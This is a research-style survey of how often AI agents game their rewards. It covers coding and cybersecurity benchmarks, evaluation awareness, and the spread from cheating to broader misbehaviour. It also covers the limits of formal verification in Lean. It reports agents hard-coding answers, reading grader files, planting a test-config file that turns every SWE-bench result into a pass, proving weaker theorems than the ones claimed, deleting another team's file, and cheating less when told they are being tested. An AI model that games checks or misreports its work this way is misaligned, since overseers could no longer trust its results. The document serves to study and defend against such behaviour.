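The measured rate at which AI models game their objectives depends on the tasks as well as the model. A model that games half of the tasks that have loopholes will have a rate of 5% on a benchmark where one task in ten has a loophole, and 50% on a benchmark where every task has one. The rate also depends on whether an honest solution exists and on who decides what counts as gaming.

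*EvilGenie* shows how much the measured rate depends on the definition of reward hacking. The benchmark has 154 hard programming problems, with most of the tests in a file that the agent can read and edit. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, hard-coded test answers 2.1% of the time. Another 20.7% of the time, it wrote a heuristic, such as a program that works through small inputs and returns one fixed answer for all large ones. *EvilGenie* counts heuristics separately from reward hacking because they may be an honest best effort. Including them would raise the rate from about 2% to 23%.

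Rates also depend on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. When the prompt did not forbid cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved it. Only 41.5% of attempts succeeded, so successful attempts that involved cheating made up about 15% of all attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier audit by NIST, a US government agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The different denominators explain only a small part of that contrast. The audits also covered different selections of models, and NIST counted tasks that a model solved with an answer it had found online. It identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models.

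Nearly all published rates of gaming come from tasks that a program scores. Studies of learned rewards usually report a gap instead, the difference between a policy's score from the reward model and its score from a better judge. A gap can't be converted into a rate, because an average gap of 20 points on a 100-point scale may mean that the reward model added 20 points to every response, or that it gave 100 points to the one response in five that deserved zero. So we can't tell which scorer the policies gamed more by comparing a 14% cheating rate on coding tasks with a 20-point gap on medical answers.

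### Four benchmarks with different designs

Three other benchmarks differ from *EvilGenie* in whether an honest solution exists and what counts as gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, so that only a cheating program can pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents practical jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, with shortcuts available. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel, and compares their results on visible and hidden tests.

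| Benchmark | Honest solution? | What counts as gaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Any pass | GPT-5: 76% on bug fixes, 2.9% on short puzzles |
| *EvilGenie* | Yes, on 145 of 154 problems | Hard-coding answers or changing the tests | 0.7% to 2.1% on the 145, for three agents |
| Thaman | Yes | Actions that break a set of rules, found in the agent's logs | 0% to 13.9%, for 13 models |
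| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Gaps of about 43 to 48 points for Claude Code |

In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, the wording of the prompt could affect cheating rates as much as the choice of tasks. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the specification "and pass all tests", so a model that cheated was breaking one instruction to obey another. The rate fell to 1% under a stricter prompt that told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. On bug fixes in real software projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

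These figures come from tasks where honest work can't succeed, so they probably overstate how often models cheat in ordinary work. Honest work can also fail on the nine remaining *EvilGenie* problems, because their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The three agents hard-coded answers to two, three and four of these nine.

Thaman's tasks are closer to normal use, but the rules for spotting exploits are debatable. In one run, o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. It found a folder of the grader's metadata and copied the answers from it. The task instructions didn't mention the folder, and Thaman counts any reading of it as an exploit. An employer who had left an index next to the log might consider it sensible to use it. Among models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of exploits included an explicit rationale, often about saving time.

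When Thaman removed access to such files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed almost as many tasks as before. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks, although the available exploits were the same. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. The increases for the two Claude models are each too small to distinguish from chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models.

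In SpecBench, each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. This is too strong, because an honest programmer can get each feature right and still make mistakes connecting them. Some agents clearly did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But the gaps also tended to be larger for larger programs, as we would expect from ordinary bugs.

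The same problem makes it hard to tell whether more capable models game more. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, but those models may just be worse at building large programs. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *EvilGenie*, cheating declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. But a fixed benchmark gets easier for each new model, so these models may still cheat as often on harder tasks.

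### Rates reported in 2026

METR reported some very high cheating rates in 2026. According to Rogero, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set. The model tried various elaborate ways to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. Like o3's rates in 2025, the 80% figure applies to particular tasks. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up on its main suite of software tasks. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

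Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs for each of five models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating may have missed some cases.

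METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer of their cybersecurity test worked.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. TechCrunch's article on the tracker, published in Ukrainian by InternetUA as *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

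The order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But the gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad, covering crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one example, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was using.

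Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on the tracker, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark with different tasks, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

Fable 5.2 also cheated less when told it was being tested. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a sentence to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, any benchmark that a model recognises as a test will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

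Anthropic's own tests don't establish the size of this effect. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. The company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Reasoning training and exploit rates

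Capability alone doesn't seem to explain why some models cheat more than others. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. Much of the research on which techniques matter is about reinforcement learning for reasoning, where programs usually check the answers.

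Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's rule-based reward. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the difference was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four task families.

R1-Zero thus had a high rate of gaming, and its reinforcement learning used no learned reward. As Thaman acknowledges, the comparison with V3 doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gaming, because the two models' later training differed in other ways. R1-Zero never had V3's supervised training, which may have taught V3 to do tasks in the expected way.

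Thaman found a similar pattern within the other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, for example, while the reasoning model o3 had 11.8%. Anthropic's models fit the pattern only because Thaman classes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, as more focused on reasoning than the newer Sonnet 4.5, at 0%. The difference could equally be because Anthropic got better at suppressing exploits.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have broader evidence from four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers made the second model by giving the first one reasoning training. The researchers tested the models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The exploit rate was higher after reasoning training in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings,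 or about four times the original rate, and 43% in the others.

The concentration in coding makes sense if the models had learned similar exploits during training, since all of them had trained on mathematics and code with answers checked by programs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also consider that the models may have generalised from harmless reasoning. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the original models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

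In one of the four pairs, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the rate rose by 56%. In Thaman's comparison, R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's. The two comparisons used different tasks, and R1 had supervised and preference-based training that R1-Zero lacked, so neither figure is a general estimate of the effect of reasoning training. Several models in the four pairs had also trained on reward models, so program-computed rewards alone may not explain the increase.

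Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six had higher exploit rates at the higher level, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

### Tricks and general reward-seeking

A model that cheats more after training may have learned separate tricks or a general tendency to do whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, trained each to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and observed which preference it followed. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

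This method could detect the tendency whether the grader was a program or a model, because it varies only what the tested model believes about the grader. The result comes from a single training run, and later safety training might weaken the tendency or hide it.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues proposed a reason such a tendency might spread. Their mathematical framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

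Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts in one environment. A trick that works only there can earn reward in all 10,000, and so can a general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward in only 100 attempts, while the general habit can still earn it in all of them. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that training amplifies a mistake more readily when many tasks accept it. But honest problem-solving also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't determine whether a model becomes more competent or more attentive to its grader.

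### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic documents to teach a model about possible exploits, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its scores also worsened on all six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. Rogero lists deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research among the results.

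Two comparisons suggest that the cheating caused the misbehaviour to spread. Misbehaviour on the six tests didn't increase in a run that used the same coding environments but penalised cheating, and the synthetic documents didn't increase it by themselves. The same spread occurred when the researchers described the exploits in a prompt instead of using the documents.

Later RLHF training, which used a learned reward to try to remove the misbehaviour, eliminated it in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did more to stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

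In the experiment behind these findings, researchers deliberately gave a model knowledge of exploits and trained it on tasks where those exploits worked. The findings show that the spread can happen in realistic coding environments, but they don't provide a rate for released models.

### Comparable evidence for learned rewards

There is less evidence about whether gaming a learned reward leads to similar misbehaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to deceive human graders. This is a more serious failure than padding an answer, because the model is rewarded for misleading a person. Thaman cites a study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on examples of low-stakes reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Because the models were given these examples, the study doesn't show what happens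 when a policy discovers a reward model's errors for itself.

The cases from ordinary training on learned rewards are milder. For example, neither OpenAI's goblins nor the false claims of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model involved sabotage or interference with monitoring. But most of these studies measured the quality of answers and did not test for such behaviour, so its absence from their results is weak evidence that it does not occur.

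Tests of finished models seldom use a human-style judgement as the score either. One exception is a customer service setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where the agent must send every customer a link for rating its performance. The agent can protect its average rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry, so the researchers measure gaming as how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for satisfied ones. This gives a gaming rate for a score based on opinion, but the rate measures how the agent selects who gives a rating, and a program that averaged the ratings perfectly would have the same weakness.

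AI judges can also knowingly give wrong labels, which a test suite can't do. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges based on Claude did so up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. A policy trained on those labels could earn undeserved reward without finding any exploit.

Researchers could train one copy of a model with a flawed scoring program and another with an equally flawed reward model, then give both the six tests of wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues used.

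## Formal verification: an exact check of a specification that may be wrong

A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them, and another program can check the proof. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a data compression library, into the programming language Lean. De Moura (2026), the language's creator, reports in the talk *Lean* that the new code passed the test suite and that the model then proved it correct for every possible input.

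But someone has to decide what "correct" means. One natural requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that copies every file unchanged meets this requirement without compressing anything.

### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is software for writing statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a program to check. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so one file can contain a program, a claim about it and a proof of the claim.

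A tester could check the claim that reversing a list never changes its length by trying twenty lists. A proof can cover every list in two steps. The first shows that the claim holds for the empty list, and the second shows that if it holds for some list, it also holds after adding one more element. A program that dropped an element only from lists with more than a million elements would probably pass the tests, but nobody could prove the claim about it.

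People and AI models can look for a proof by any method, including guesswork, but they must produce a complete formal proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, which suits AI systems that produce many wrong attempts. If the kernel works, it never accepts a wrong proof of the formal statement.

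Kernels can have bugs too, and in 2026 AI agents became good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) mentions two reports from August on *soundness* bugs, which can let a kernel accept a false statement. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. A false proof would have to exploit a bug in every kernel to pass the check.

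Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it accepts only proofs consistent with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The official kernel checked that proof. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in another language, Rust.

Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This contrasts sharply with METR's findings on other scoring code, but it is an informal observation, not a systematic search.

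The rules that the kernel applies could also be inconsistent. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding the assumption that infinitely many very large sets of a certain kind exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who trusts the set theory therefore has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

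### A specification for sorting

GenProg's sorting program always returned an empty list. If the specification had required only that the output be in order, a proof assistant would have accepted a one-line proof that the program met it for every input.

The obvious repairs leave other gaps. The table shows what a useless program could return for the input 3, 1, 3 while provably meeting each specification:

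| Specification | Useless program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| In order, same length as the input | Return a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | Keep one copy of each value and fill up with the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, and a permutation of the input | None | 1, 3, 3 |

A *permutation* of the input contains each value exactly as often as the input does. If it is also ordered, it must list all the copies of the smallest value, then all the copies of the next smallest, and so on. Only one list fits, so any two programs that meet a specification requiring an ordered permutation return the same output for every input.

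Even this specification omits things a user may want. A program could try every ordering of the input until it finds one that is in order. It would be provably correct but very slow, because 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings. When sorting people by age, a user may also want those of the same age to stay in their previous order, but the specification allows them to come out in any order.

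A proof check therefore eliminates one of the four sources of error in a proxy, estimation error, and leaves very little risk of another, a faulty checking program. The designer can still choose the wrong quantity, in which case the proof guarantees only that the program meets the wrong specification.

### Requirements that nothing tests

The empty list meets the first specification *vacuously*, meaning that the requirement holds only because the situation it describes never arises. Engineers know this problem from *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach and checks whether a property always holds. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", written as

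AG(req → AF grant).

AG means "at every point the system can reach", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens next". A system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies the property, even if the part that grants requests doesn't work.

One way to detect a vacuous pass is to replace "grant" with a condition that can never be true. The new property can hold only if there are no requests, so if it passes, the original passed vacuously. Another way is to use the model checker to find an *interesting witness*, which here is a run of the system that contains a request and satisfies the property.

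Beer and colleagues, who described such a method in 1997, reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite later studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. They also note that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, so an engineer may wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter to them. The 20% figure therefore fairly measures how often early specifications go untested, but not how often verified designs are faulty.

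Mathematical theorems can be vacuous too. If a theorem assumes that n is greater than 5 and also less than 3, no number meets both assumptions and any conclusion follows. In a discussion among Lean users about AI proofs of open problems, Rute (2025) warned that an AI could make a proof look believable by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, but added that such misleading proofs had been rare so far.

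### Where verified systems failed

Two studies looked for bugs in software that came with machine-checked proofs. In the first, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

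One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. For instance, CompCert compiled a comparison of −1 with a value of 0 or 1 as if −1 were a huge positive number.

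Two other bugs came from an incomplete specification of the target processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available, because the specification did not include this limit. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such numbers, and it did.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, although they found bugs in those stages of all the other compilers they tested. They also found no wrong-code bugs in a newer version of CompCert, whose proof covered more of the front end, after about six years of processor time.

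The second study, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- **Connecting code (11 bugs).** Unverified code linked the verified part to the network and the disk. In one system, it erased the old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between these steps lost data.
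- **Verification tools (3 bugs).** One build tool stopped reading after the verifier's first message and missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then reported success for any program, including one that asserted a contradiction.
- **Specifications (2 bugs).** One specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. The other was for a photo-sharing program, where a check meant to confirm that the photo had arrived looked at the accompanying post instead. The program had already confirmed that the post was there, so the check could never fail.

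Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the system's protection against repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. The system's developers knew that the specification did not require this protection. They did not consider the omission a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include the protection. But a user who relies on the proof could easily assume that a bank transfer, for example, will go through only once.

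The faults in the two studies were distributed as follows:

| System | In the verified parts | In the specification | In unverified surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (bugs in generated code) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 14 |

One of the 14 is a borderline case. Code generated from a verified program ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a failure the proof did not rule out because it did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding runtime, but it could equally count as a gap in the specification.

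The researchers spent more than eight months on the three systems and specifically looked for errors in the verified protocols. In four widely used systems without proofs, a year of bug reports included 12 protocol errors. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Together with the CompCert results, though, the counts are good evidence that proofs prevent errors in the parts they cover.

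Fonseca and colleagues attribute this success to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if the program has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. If honest developers leave a bug in 1% of components and unrelated flaws would hide 1% of those bugs, one component in 10,000 will have a hidden bug.

Optimisation undermines this argument, because the bug and the flaw are no longer unrelated. A policy rewarded for passing verification earns nothing when the verifier catches a bug, so training can only reinforce bugs that the verifier misses. With the faulty build tool, for example, a program that made the prover run out of memory could have earned the full reward.

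### When the proven theorem is weaker than the intended one

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, around 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by and for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what such code does and does not establish. In about 38 of 290 cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

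OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and the post suggests that the company released whatever was ready. When the post appeared, nobody had systematically tested all of the code, although the post's author saw no reason to expect failures. Even if all of it passes, Lean will not have checked the main theorems of those 38 or so papers.

AI systems have also misreported what they proved. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents software that organises AI agents to translate statistics papers into Lean and check their proofs. Without the software, the same language model reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. With it, separate agents write and review the work, and each formal statement has to match the paper before any agent tries to prove it. The software then records a fingerprint of the statement to expose later changes. Wang tested the software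 on three published papers with known errors. It found the known error in each, and none of its verdicts went beyond what the Lean code showed.

People who publish machine-checked results can make the same mistake. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one small website. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

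These cases show how easily a model that writes both the statement and the proof could choose a weaker statement to earn a reward, though none of them shows that a model has done so. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar exploit in the Countdown puzzles, where one model changed the target to a number it could reach.

A model that has to prove someone else's statement can still benefit from that person's mistakes. Xena Project gives an example of a mistake that would not help. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c, and states that

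aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

whenever n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a careless version that allows any natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as a well-formed claim, but no correct kernel will accept a proof of it.

People therefore tend to notice mistakes that make a theorem false, because nobody can prove it, while mistakes that make it too easy lead to a quick proof. Suppose researchers formalise 1,000 open problems and misstate 50, making 25 false and 25 too easy. If an AI system proves all 25 easy statements and 1% of the 950 correct ones, it will have about 35 proofs, and roughly 70% of them will be of the wrong theorem, although the researchers stated 95% of the problems correctly. The share of wrong theorems would be lower for a stronger system, since it would solve more of the correctly stated problems.

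Some formal statements are too long to check by eye. A Xena Project post reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the most exotic groups.

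The Xena Project considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, because if one definition described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is much weaker evidence against definitions that include too much, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

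### Checking the statement and the axioms

Xena Project recommends checking four things about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only acceptable axioms, and whether other kernels accept it. Even compiling the code can be hard. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena Project reports that compiling it was possible only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

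An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a dishonest author can add the desired conclusion as an axiom, and the kernel will accept the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless. Any other axiom needs an explanation, and one in particular means that part of the proof is missing. Rute estimated that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, although one might be reasonable if it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise.

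The list of axioms a proof uses can change even if the file doesn't. The Artificial Wasteland audit includes a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two standard axioms in one version of Lean and all three in the next, because Lean's library had changed. Checking that a proof uses only permitted axioms is therefore safer than requiring an exact list.

For proofs that may be deliberately misleading, a category that includes AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, describes how to set it up:

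1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank.
2. The AI system or other author submits a separate solution file.
3. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms.

Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox to keep malicious code away from the rest of the machine. It then checks the proof outside the sandbox and confirms that the proven statement is the one in the challenge file. A model can no longer get credit for a narrower theorem, an added axiom or a redefined symbol. This protection is stronger than preventing an agent from editing its own tests, because it covers the meaning of the statement as well as the file.

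The protection still depends on the sandbox and comparator's own code working correctly, and on the kernels not all sharing a bug. It also depends on the challenge file stating the right requirements. If the trusted person who wrote it forgot to require that a sorting program's output be a permutation of its input, comparator will confirm that a program that always returns an empty list meets the challenge.

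Engineers can test a specification before relying on it. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a verified program's code, then checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification may not require whatever the disabled code did. The tool rediscovered the missing protection against repeated requests after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function it modified. The same approach, applied to a sorting program with the weakest specification, would soon show that the program still passes verification when its output is deleted.

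They also tried proving consequences of the specification. A counter that receives one request to add 1 should go up by 1, but they proved from the servers' specification that the counter could reach any value, which made the omission obvious. Both methods work best for someone who already suspects what might be missing, or who at least recognises an absurd result.

If the kernel is sound and the statement to be proved is protected from changes, a formal check can eliminate nearly every checking error, but the designer may still choose the wrong specification. This mistake is easiest to avoid when the intended objective is mathematical and short, as with Fermat's Last Theorem or sorting numbers. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes medical advice helpful, and proving that the advice met some simpler condition would have the same problem as using an incomplete rubric, because advice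 could meet the condition without being helpful.

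## Which fixes work for which kind of reward

Protecting a test file does nothing about a reward model that overvalues long answers, and collecting more human preferences doesn't stop an agent from editing the test file. Most remedies address one or two of the four sources of error in a proxy:

| Source of error | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete quantity | Add the missing requirement, or a judge for what the tests leave out |
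| Faulty checking program | More tests, hidden tests, fuzzing, audits |
| Poor estimate by a fitted model | KL penalty, early stopping, ensembles, new labels |
| Tampering | Separate the scorer from the agent, monitor the agent's actions |

Only the third row is specific to learned rewards. Another group of fixes changes what the policy learns from the score without changing the score itself.

### Attacking the checker before training

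The simplest repair for a weak test suite is to add tests. Suppose a wrong program fails on 10% of inputs. It passes three random tests 73% of the time, but passes 105 only about once in 60,000. But a program that fails on one input in 10,000 still passes 105 random tests 99% of the time. Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to copy the expected outputs, but a hidden test is no more likely than a visible one to expose a rare fault.

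Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, searches for faults by *fuzzing* the checker, which means feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs. A program generates answers with known defects, such as a response that mentions the right number but gives a different final answer. A weak checker and a stricter one then judge the same answers. Any wrong answer that only the weak checker accepts points to a missing check. Ray added checks one at a time and measured the share of wrong answers that still passed:

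| Task | Weakest checker | Step that removed the most errors | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 83.3% | Require a marked final answer (83.3% → 23.3%) | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 87.4% | Check the values passed to the tool (74.8% → 37.4%) | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.0% | Ignore printed text and check returned values (55.0% → 26.0%) | 0% |

The zeros apply only to the generated cases. Ray designed both the defects and the checks that catch them, so an exploit that Ray didn't think of would appear in neither. The weak checkers were also deliberately bad, so the starting rates can't be used to estimate the rates for checkers that developers use. The experiment does show that an exploit can take little effort. When a simple search kept whichever arithmetic answers scored best on the weak checker, the average reward reached 0.967 while only 15.4% of the answers were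 correct.

Ray also tried existing open-source checkers. One accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers, all of which contained the right number without marking it as the final answer. Another accepted none of the 60. Ray treats the second checker's narrower range of formats as a drawback of its strictness, but it still accepted all 40 right answers, so any right answers it rejects would be in formats outside this sample. A third checker rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them, so this result doesn't show that it can recognise a wrong call.

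Fuzzing therefore works much like the leakage check that Zhang ran before training. It finds known types of fault quickly, and a developer can rerun the same cases to confirm that a patch works. The developer still doesn't know how many faults remain.

### Separating the scorer from the agent

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search for flaws in whole benchmarks. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's scoring code, list its weaknesses and build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

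BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit was a nine-line file. The benchmark restores its known test files before scoring but leaves any new files in place. The testing software automatically loads a configuration file with a particular name, so an agent can add one that changes every result to a pass.

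Wang and colleagues then had a second agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers continued with those four, alternating attacks and patches for three rounds. The hackable share fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on two benchmarks for web browsing and desktop use.

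These figures describe the benchmarks that had already responded well to patching. In several others, the agent and the scorer shared an environment or a process, and Wang and colleagues conclude that no code patch can fix that design. The developers would have to move the scorer somewhere the agent can't reach. "Zero" also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. A similar procedure had labelled the kernel benchmark robust, but that didn't guarantee that it was.

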